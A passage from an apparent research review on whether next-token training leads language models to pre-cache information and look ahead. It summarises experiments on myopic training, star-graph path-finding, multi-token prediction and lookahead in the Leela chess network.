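The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero, and no better at p = 1. The normal networks learned the task even at p = 0.01, where about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Probes supported the explanation that the normal networks compute each number's sine when it arrives and retrieve it later. After the first layer of a normal network, a linear probe could read the current number's sine but not the earlier ones, which became readable only after the second layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because sin(10x) has almost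 no linear relationship with x.

Multiplication is a less contrived test. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. The normal and myopic models both multiplied numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the normal model was right 99 per cent of the time and the myopic model 26 per cent.

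In another test, Wu and colleagues used filler zeros to pad numbers of up to five digits to ten places instead of five, which gave the network more positions to compute in. The normal model improved, reaching 99 per cent accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39 per cent to 5. Padding zeros are easy to predict, so myopic training does not reward the network for doing any multiplication at those positions, and the longer input probably makes the relevant digits harder for attention to find.

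These tasks show that ordinary gradient descent can produce pre-caching when a network has too few layers to solve them without it. They don't measure how much training on ordinary text rewards pre-caching.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues next trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million short passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They trained one model normally and another myopically. A third, the local myopic model, took the states at earlier positions from a frozen copy of the normal model, so it could use all its own computation for the current token. A fourth had no access to earlier positions.

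| Model | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model typically assigned the actual next token a probability about 11 per cent lower than the normal model did. Reading earlier positions reduces the normal model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. Most of the information that later positions use is therefore available even when training never rewards an earlier position for supplying it. This is the main evidence for breadcrumbs in ordinary text.

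The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so the normal model seems to lose little accuracy on the present token by preparing for later ones. This is probably an underestimate, because the bonus is defined for the best possible weights, which a single training run is unlikely to find. Consistent with a small trade-off, the myopic model had slightly lower loss than the normal one near the start of a passage, where there was little earlier computation to use, but fell behind as the passage grew longer.

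Wu and colleagues tested whether size matters using Pythia, a family of publicly available language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each model further on ten million sequences of 64 tokens, once normally and once myopically. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap between the two versions grew with size, and they concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

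That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker than the one with GPT-2. The Pythia models had already been fully trained in the normal way, so they contained whatever pre-caching that training had produced. The experiment measured how much a model deteriorates when training stops rewarding preparation, which may differ from how well it would do if training had never rewarded it. The measured gap could be too small if some of the old preparation survived, or too large if the models were still adjusting to the change. The amount of adjustment also varied with model size. Wu and colleagues used smaller batches for the larger models, so the 2.8-billion-weight model went through eight times as many weight updates as the 14-million-weight one on the same data.

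They also measured the two parts of the gradient in saved checkpoints of the 410-million-weight Pythia model. The part from each position's own loss stayed larger than the part from later losses throughout training.

### Features that arise because positions share weights

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of models that retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as they read the name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". This could be pre-caching, but it could also be circuit sharing. If some texts state the location straight after the name, a circuit that retrieves the location would help predict the next word there, and the same circuit would also run where the next word is "is".

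Rofin and colleagues separated these possibilities by splitting the gradient into three parts. They took the network's state at one position i and one layer, and compared the usual gradient with one that treats this state as fixed, marked "sg" for "stop gradient" below. If $L_j$ is the loss at position j, then

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i}\big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}} .$$

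The direct part passes through the chosen state to the prediction at the same position, and the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through the state, but it changes weights that the network also uses to compute that state.

Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave the network one set of weights for positions before a chosen point and another for positions after it. They tried every combination of the two changes on two small tasks, with ten random starts for each.

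Both tasks use a vocabulary of three tokens and begin with ten random ones. In Majority, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most common in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat whichever token most often came right after A. For example, in A B C A B A C B A B, the token B follows A three times and C follows it once, so the next ten tokens are all B. In the natural solution, the first layer marks each position whose previous token was A, and the second layer collects the tokens at the marked positions. During the random tokens, these marks don't help predict the next token.

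| Task | Normal, same weights | Normal, separate weights | Myopic, same weights | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The figures are accuracies on the first token after the random ones. Myopic models could learn Majority because counting tokens is directly useful once the random part ends. They couldn't properly learn Conditioned Majority, even with the same weights at every position, because circuit sharing can only copy a feature from a position where it is directly useful, and the mark isn't directly useful at any position.

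Rofin and colleagues also used probes to measure how well the networks represented the relevant features during the random tokens. In both tasks, the representation was weakest when they blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and stronger when they restored either one. Either mechanism can therefore produce a feature that has no use at the current token.

For larger tasks, they also developed a way to attribute a feature to the three parts of the gradient. They trained a network, used probes to locate the feature, and then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the repeat, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form, and added up the results.

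Rofin and colleagues applied this to a six-layer network trained on the moves of random games of Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. Earlier researchers had found that such networks track the whole board, including squares that don't affect the next move. They called an occupied square useless for a given prediction if changing the colour of its piece would not change which moves were legal. At every layer, probes decoded the state of useful squares more accurately than that of useless ones.

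| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for each part's total contribution. For useless squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared contributions were both positive, and the shared one appears to be larger. Much of the apparent forethought in this network may therefore be a side effect of using the same weights at every position. The figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares, and Rofin and colleagues found that the results varied considerably during the game.

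### Gaps of 0.12 and 0.76

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten random starts was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reading-comprehension passages | Simple children's stories |
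| Network | 12 layers, 768 numbers per state | 4 layers, 128 numbers per state |
| Training data | 4.6 million sequences, seen once | 256,000 sequences, seen about four times |
| Weight updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Size alone can't explain the difference, because the gap grew with size in the Pythia experiment, but here the smaller network has the larger gap. As in the sine task, a four-layer network may depend more on work done at earlier positions because it has fewer layers to compute with at the current one. Preparation may also help more on the stories than on the passages, although nobody has tested this. With only 1,000 updates, some of the gap could come from the myopic model learning more slowly. The two loss curves separated very early in training.

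The two groups also seem to have blocked the gradient in different places. In attention, each position has a key, which affects how much later positions read from it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The network computes both by multiplying the position's state by trained weights. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient at the state, so later losses could still train the key and value weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the network has computed the keys and values. Those weights then learn only from each position's attention to itself, so the network isn't trained to make a position's information useful to later positions. Some of the 0.76 may come from this extra restriction.

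Neither group tried both cuts on the same network, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. The 0.12 figure is probably the better guide to ordinary text, because it comes from a larger network, trained for longer, with a cut that removed less besides pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues also used probes to study what the story models were preparing. The probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from normal and myopic models, so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching. The exception was how far into the original story a token appeared. In the middle layers, the later losses contributed more to this feature than the direct loss did. This one feature is unlikely to account for the 0.76 gap, and most of what the normal model prepared remains unidentified.

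### Larger models since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated myopic training from scratch on a model larger than GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The closest larger experiment gave preparation for later tokens a separate place in the network instead of blocking it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) starts from the same division between present and future gradients. Monea, Godey and colleagues suspected that predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete when the network must do both in the same state.

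Monea and colleagues insert an extra position after every token. The network reads the token at the original position and makes its prediction at the extra one. Later positions can always read the original positions, but they can read an extra position only while it is within the last 64 tokens. The original positions can therefore specialise in preparing for later words. The extra positions also give the network more computation, so the researchers trained a control that has them but uses the same position to make the prediction and store information for later. They trained models from scratch on 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

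| Weights | Standard model | Extra positions, roles combined | Extra positions, roles separate | Benefit of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

The separated model beat the standard one at every size, by a margin that grew from 0.042 to 0.068. Monea and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models. But compared with the control, the advantage from separation was about 0.02 at every size, so the growth came from the extra computation. On four other collections of text, the advantage from separation was between 0.05 and 0.10, with no steady trend. The competition between the two roles therefore seems real but small, and there is little evidence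 from these models that it gets worse with size. The 0.02 advantage happens to match GPT-2's local myopia bonus, which also measures how much preparing for later predictions harms present ones, though in a different way.

The experiment is also evidence that normal training uses available room for preparation. At every distance up to 512 tokens, the original positions in the separated model received relatively more gradient from later losses than positions in a standard model did. When Monea and colleagues let the trained models read only the 64 most recent stored states, the separated model's loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's. This is consistent with heavier preparation, but it doesn't show how much of that preparation is pre-caching and how much is breadcrumbs.

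Another way to study the competition is to reward anticipation more than usual. Multi-token prediction does this by adding outputs that must predict tokens further ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) defines the anticipation cost of such a method as the harm to next-token prediction divided by the improvement in how well a probe can read later tokens from the last layer. At the model size tested, pushing more information about later tokens into that layer eventually made next-token prediction worse. This ratio varied greatly between methods, and for two existing ones it was about a hundred times that of the best LightMTP version.

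Researchers have also cut gradients between layers, a method easily confused with myopic training. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), each block of layers learns from its own loss and receives no gradient from the blocks above. Models trained this way performed worse than normally trained ones, and the gap more than doubled between two blocks and four. With four blocks, the gap shrank as the models grew, up to 400 million weights. Cutting gradients between layers can disrupt any computation that takes many layers, including lookahead at a single position, so it can't isolate preparation for later tokens.

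### Lookahead that myopic training still rewards

Myopic training still rewards forecasting a later word when the forecast helps the present prediction. When a network forecasts "orange" after "she peeled" and so favours "an", the loss at "peeled" trains both the forecast and the prediction. That gradient stays within one position, so blocking gradients between positions does not affect it. The same applies to judging possible rhymes in Maxwell's cheese poem. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus similarly separates whether a model thinks about the future from whether training rewards it for accuracy on later tokens.

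Myopic training could still make lookahead harder. A forecast at "peeled" may depend on features that earlier positions prepare under ordinary training, and the failure on Conditioned Majority shows that some useful circuits cannot develop without such preparation. But myopic training also frees some capacity for the present token. None of the experiments measured whether networks use that capacity for lookahead, as they could.

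Wu and colleagues suggested that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because they would compute only what helps predict the next token. But searching through possible continuations could also make that prediction more accurate, so myopic training might not remove the kind of internal search that worried Maxwell.

Rofin and colleagues found evidence in a much larger model that preparation and forecasting are separate. They studied Gemma 2, a two-billion-weight language model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's state into thousands of features. They removed one feature at a time from the token where it was most active. They divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the immediate prediction, so a high ratio means the feature mainly affects later predictions. Features with very high or very low ratios were often about code or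 formal structure. One feature for class and method definitions in programs had a ratio of about 13,700.

They also trained a simple linear forecaster to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the state at one position. If the model's forecasts came mainly from pre-caching, this forecaster should have relied most on features with high ratios. The correlation was negative at every distance, so features that mattered more to later tokens tended to contribute less to forecasting them. The sine task and Conditioned Majority suggest why, since a computed sine or a mark for "the last token was A" is useful at a later position but doesn't indicate which token will come next.

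Rofin and colleagues took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They concluded that a model can forecast later tokens because the features useful at different positions overlap, not because the model plans implicitly. The result is evidence against pre-caching as the main source of this ability, but it is much weaker evidence against lookahead. A network that works out "orange" in order to choose "an" would show the same pattern, since the feature it uses immediately would also forecast a later token. To distinguish lookahead from accidental overlap, a researcher would have to change the expected noun inside the network and see whether the article changes too.

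## Tasks that need lookahead: where training finds it and where it fails

Even if next-token prediction rewards lookahead, a network learns it only if gradient descent finds weights that implement it. Researchers have tested whether it does on small artificial tasks where the correct next token depends on something several steps away. Ordinary next-token training fails on some surprisingly simple ones.

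### A first step that depends on the last

The best-known of these tasks comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several paths of equal length lead out from a start node, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. This star graph has two paths of five nodes each, counting the start:

```
       31 -- 8 -- 65 -- 20
      /
    47
      \
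       12 -- 90 -- 3 -- 58
```

The model receives the graph as a list of connections in random order (90 to 3, 47 to 31, 65 to 20 and so on), not as a drawing, followed by the start, 47, and the goal, 58. The correct answer is 47, 12, 90, 3, 58. Both 12 and 31 connect to 47, and nothing about either number shows which one leads to 58, so the model has to follow the connections. The easiest way is to work backwards from 58 to 3, then to 90, then to 12. The node numbers are random in every graph, so memorizing old answers doesn't help with new graphs.

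Teacher forcing makes every step after the first easy. When the model predicts the node after 12, its input already contains the true answer so far, "47, 12". It can ignore the goal and just find the connection that starts with 12. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. A network that has learned the shortcut still has to guess the first step. Guessing between two paths gives a log loss of 0.69 at that token, and working out the path would reduce that loss to zero, so the objective rewards lookahead here.

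Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. A small transformer, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network of a different design, all did little better than guessing. GPT-2 Large's accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Paths × nodes per path | Guessing | Normal training | Trained on first step only | Answer reversed | No teacher forcing |
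|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first step to check that they had learned the shortcut. On all but the 20-path graphs, the models then followed the path from that step to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

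GPT-2 Large also failed when it had only the first step to learn, which suggests that the easy later steps weren't just distracting it from the hard one. The shortcut seems to do harm by letting the network predict the later steps without tracing the path, which those steps could otherwise have taught it to do. A network left with only the first step must get a whole chain of operations right before its loss improves. If the chain had four operations, with ten candidates for each, only one of 10,000 combinations would work. This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan point out an exception. A network already inclined to repeat one operation throughout the chain would have only ten possibilities to try.

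Reversing the answer removes the difficulty because the model no longer needs lookahead. If it must write 58, 3, 90, 12, 47, each step is a single lookup. Another remedy is to train without teacher forcing, with dummy tokens replacing the true answer in the input both in training and in use. The model then has to work out every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned most of the graphs this way, but the small transformer learned only the smallest and Mamba learned none. On the graph with five paths of five nodes, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was working backwards from the goal.

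Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same thing could happen with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later confesses to being a double agent. A model that has read the betrayal and the confession can easily predict how the plot resolves, so it may never learn that the author planned the resolution before writing the betrayal. They didn't test this, and they said it was unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

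### Learning a long chain from shorter ones

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that small changes to the task make it learnable even with teacher forcing. One change lets the goal be any node on the path. When the goal is 90 instead of 58, for example, the model only has to trace back from 90 to 12, which is part of the longer route from 58. Another change mixes graphs of different sizes. A third trains the model on branching trees and tests it on star graphs.

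Frydenlund argues that each change works because it gives the network shorter versions of the same problem to learn from. The shortcut remains available in some of these variants, so its presence alone can't explain the failure. A lack of capacity can't explain it either, because Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) showed that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

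Frydenlund also doubted that planning is the hard part. In one variant, the model had to begin by pairing the first and last nodes of each path. This requires following every path but not choosing between them, yet only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The difficulty seems to be following a long chain of connections. All of the remedies worked less well as paths became longer or more numerous. One of them, varying the goal, succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with Bachmann and Nagarajan's original settings.

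Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long a chain models can learn without such help. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes after the start) and asked only for the first step. A transformer with 1.6 million weights learned depth 3 and failed at depth 4. The drawn graph and the smallest graphs in Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 experiments have depth 4, so those experiments seem to have started just beyond the depth a small network can learn.

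Much larger models did only slightly better. Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights also reached only 3, though it handled more paths. Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 5. GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't fine-tune, reached 7 when the prompt contained worked examples. Xu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's written reasoning, so it had to choose the first node in one forward pass.

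Training fails to find chains that the networks can carry out. Models trained directly on graphs of depth 6, 7 and 8 never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower graphs could do so at those depths. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write the backward path before answering, it solved graphs of depth 20 after just 20 weight updates.

With the right mixture of examples, even a small network can learn a much deeper search within one pass. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer transformer on more general graphs, with one-way connections and many branches. They generated equal numbers of examples for each depth of lookahead from 1 to 20 steps, and designed them so that simple shortcuts would fail. After 883 million examples, the network was nearly perfect at every depth. A network trained on ordinary random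 graphs did badly even at depth 5, because most random graphs need only one or two steps.

Saparov and colleagues then traced how the successful network worked. At each node's position, it stores a set of nodes reachable from there, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If the set at 47 includes 90 and the set at 90 includes 58, one layer can add 58 to the set at 47. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers can search many steps ahead. But the method requires every node to have its own position in the prompt, and the possible endings of an unwritten line of poetry have no such positions.

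As the maximum graph size grew, the share of training runs that found the solution fell towards zero, and larger networks were no better at finding it. Letting the network write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers needed, but it still failed on larger graphs. The depth-20 result is consistent with this because writing a path backwards on a star graph takes only one lookup per step, while Saparov and colleagues' networks had to keep track of many branches.

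Lookahead is probably easier to learn from ordinary text than from star graphs of a single size, because text mixes short dependencies with long ones. But text may also resemble the random graphs, in which deep problems are too rare for a model to learn much from them. If so, next-token training on text would produce shallow lookahead more easily than deep lookahead.

### Asking for more than the next token

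If next-token training gives too weak a signal, developers can train the network to predict later tokens directly. In multi-token prediction, one shared network has several outputs, which predict the next token, the one after it, and so on from the same text. In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues proposed the version now most often used and reported improvements in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a related version to train its V3 model.

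Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested multi-token prediction on graphs and puzzles in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the model to predict one further token as well raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. They also tested trees that branch at every node, where the Clever Hans shortcut doesn't work. There, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

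The two puzzles were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, in which it finds a solution to a logical formula. The 3-SAT puzzle resembles the texts in Lin and colleagues' theorem, where predicting the first digit can require information about every possible solution.

| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Five tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
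| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

Huang and colleagues explained the benefit of training a model to predict several tokens using a simplified two-layer network and paths of three nodes: start, middle and goal. When the network predicts the middle node, it must also predict the goal that follows. The goal is in the prompt, so the first layer easily learns to fetch it. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads there. With next-token training, fetching the goal doesn't help until the second layer can use it, but the second layer can't use it until the first layer fetches it. A larger standard transformer trained to predict several tokens developed similar attention patterns.

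*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to make its own next state predictable, instead of training it to predict later words. During training, a small helper network receives the main network's final state at one position, along with the next token, and predicts the final state at the following position. The main network learns to produce states that make this prediction possible. With 200,000 training examples, the method solved nearly all star graphs of up to seven paths of seven nodes, while multi-token prediction failed on some of them. On Countdown, accuracy was 33.1 per cent with next-token training, 57.3 with multi-token prediction and 58.7 with the new method. Huang and colleagues later reached 60.3 with next-token training alone, so the benefit evidently depends a good deal on how researchers set up the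 puzzle.

Changing the text can have a similar effect. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but copied a later part of the answer to an earlier place, between special markers. The answer for the drawn graph might begin with 47, give 3 between the markers, and then continue with 12, 90, 3 and 58. The model has to trace only one step back from the goal to predict the inserted 3, and then two more steps back from 3 to predict 12.

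On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes each, this training raised accuracy from 50, 20 and 5 per cent respectively to 100 per cent, even when the model answered without first writing an inserted part. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent when the model answered this way. It reached 91 per cent only when the model first generated a later part of the path, which put some of the lookahead into its output.

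The order of prediction also matters. Diffusion language models fill in blanks across a passage instead of always writing from left to right. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several such models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths of five nodes, while the left-to-right model did no better than guessing.

### Looking ahead before filling a Sudoku cell

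Latent lookahead training, published in March 2026, makes a model take future tokens into account before each prediction. In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, for example, the first blank in a row might allow 1 or 3, while a later blank in the same row allows only 3. The first blank must then be 1, but a model that fills in the blanks in order has to consider the later one to determine this.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) run the network several times before it outputs a token. Each run adds its final state to the input as an extra position, and the model is trained to predict the next several true tokens from these positions. The extra positions can all attend to one another, so the model can use its forecast of a later token to correct its forecast of the first. They compared this method with ordinary training and with a model given the same number of blank "pause" positions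 but no lookahead targets.

| Task | Next token only | Pause positions | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logical questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Pause positions made no difference on the full-sized Sudoku, so extra computation alone wasn't enough there. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lookahead targets, because the network processes pause positions in parallel, while latent lookahead runs one pass after another. Sequential passes allow much longer chains of dependent steps, and some of the improvement may come from those extra steps.

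### What next-token training had left unlearned

The multi-token results are clearer. Huang and colleagues removed the extra outputs after training and had the network generate one token at a time. It had no more layers or steps than the network trained on next tokens alone, yet it was better at choosing the next token. So weights with a lower next-token loss existed, and next-token training had not found them. At least for these tasks, this supports nostalgebraist's doubt about Maxwell's argument, since gradient descent can fail to learn lookahead even when the loss strongly rewards it.

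Models trained on ordinary text may not lack lookahead in the same way. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. Next-token training gave a perplexity of 10.52. The models with added objectives scored between 10.83 and 11.18, an increase in log loss of 0.03 to 0.06. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. One exception was LAMBADA, a test in which the last word of a passage depends on its wider context. The best of the models with added objectives reduced perplexity on it from 20.26 to 17.83.

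The result is only weak evidence that next-token training had missed little of the learnable lookahead in web text. If it had missed a lot, the added objectives might have reduced the loss. But they may also have taken capacity away from predicting the next token, which would have hidden a real benefit. Monea and colleagues found a small competition of this kind when one state has to serve both present and later predictions.

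A network can also score perfectly on the next step and still model later steps poorly. Teoh and colleagues trained networks on turns from simulated taxi journeys through Manhattan. On familiar kinds of journey, every network's top prediction was a legal turn. When the researchers forced frequent random detours on unfamiliar journeys, the network trained only on next tokens completed 85 per cent of them validly, while the one that also predicted its next state completed 95 per cent.

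### A chess network that uses later moves

Chess provides the clearest evidence that training can produce lookahead within a single forward pass. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an outside search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and one token position for each of the 64 squares. Using one forward pass per move, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

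The researchers wanted chess positions that the network, Leela, couldn't easily evaluate by appearance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, white moves a knight to g6, black's pawn captures it, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player foresees the rook move.

To test whether Leela uses the later move, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced its internal state at one square in one layer with the state from the changed puzzle. If Leela's choice of move changes, the replaced state was carrying information Leela needed.

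The square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) mattered far more than most. Replacing its state in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The researchers had changed one square in each puzzle. Leaving out that square and the squares where the first and third moves land, replacing the state of the most influential remaining square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

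Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the best third move from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

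The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe, because they show that the network's choice depends on information about the later move. But the researchers used puzzles they had selected for needing lookahead. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also followed only the best line of play, so they don't show that Leela compares it with other lines.

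*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a 2025 follow-up, extended the tests and found signs that Leela uses information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. Leela's lookahead varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solution Leela finds in its middle layers and then abandons. It concluded that learned preferences about moves can override lookahead that is still working.

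### What these game-playing networks learned from

Leela's developers had the program play against itself, using the outside search to choose moves, and trained the network to predict which moves the search favored. The loss resembles next-token loss, since it compares the probabilities the network assigns to moves with a target. But nearly every target reflects a search through later moves, while most words in ordinary text depend on much less foresight. Unlike teacher forcing, Leela's training also never reveals part of the answer. Leela's success therefore shows what a transformer can learn to do in one pass, but is much weaker evidence of what it would learn from text.

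Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained another chess transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through moves. Jenner and colleagues say such networks arguably approach grandmaster level, though Saparov and colleagues note that networks trained to imitate search still fall short of it. Strong play alone doesn't show that a network looks ahead, since it could match many of Stockfish's judgements by recognising patterns.

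Networks can also learn to plan from reward. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a search program to imitate. Using probes, the researchers could read the routes the network planned for the boxes. The network revised these plans as it computed, and when the researchers altered the plans inside it, its moves changed to match. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, so training directly favoured moves with good later consequences, whereas next-token prediction favours matching what somebody wrote, whether or not it worked out well.

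Rofin and colleagues' Othello network did learn by next-token prediction, but its training games were random. Predicting the next move therefore required identifying the legal moves, but evaluating how good they were would not have improved the predictions.

### Would lookahead learned from chess problems carry over?

Maxwell worried about text in which a chess position is followed by the statement that black wins in six moves. Counting white's five replies, the solution is eleven moves long. Jenner and colleagues' main evidence covers three moves, and GPT-5.4 managed seven steps on star graphs, where tracing back from the goal never involves a choice. A language model is therefore unlikely to work out the whole solution in one pass before predicting its first move.

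The printed solution is better training data for lookahead than a star graph, though. With teacher forcing, the model sees the earlier moves when it predicts each later one, but they don't reveal the next move. Black's last move is a checkmate in one, Black's move before that begins a checkmate in two, and so on back to the start. Each solution therefore contains problems ranging from easy to hard, like the mixtures that worked for Frydenlund and for Saparov and colleagues. Enough text of this kind could plausibly teach a model to look a few moves ahead in chess.

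It is less clear that Leela's lookahead would be useful outside chess. Much of the machinery that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela is specific to the game, including 22 attention heads that follow the moves of knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Such heads would be of little use for predicting the text of a poem or a business plan. A more general routine would need to represent possible actions and their results in many subjects, and nothing in the chess experiments shows a model doing this.

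The language models Xu and colleagues tested could handle star graphs of depth 3 to 5 without examples or special training, which is some evidence of a more general skill. The models' earlier training had taught them to follow short chains in an unfamiliar graph. However, tracing connections stated in a prompt is a much narrower skill than choosing among plans by how well they meet a goal, and Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general. Developers train models like GPT-5.4 by reward as well as on text, so we can't credit the skill to next-token prediction alone.

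None of these experiments included a direct test, which would train two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the chess problems, then compare how far ahead each model looks in other subjects.

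## What models do with extra computation before each prediction

A Ray's 2020 claim covered pondering as well as lookahead. If training rewards better predictions, and a network can make them by computing for longer, training should teach it to do so. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, so researchers test this by giving the network a way to do more, then checking whether it uses the extra computation and whether its log loss falls.

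### A network that learns when to stop

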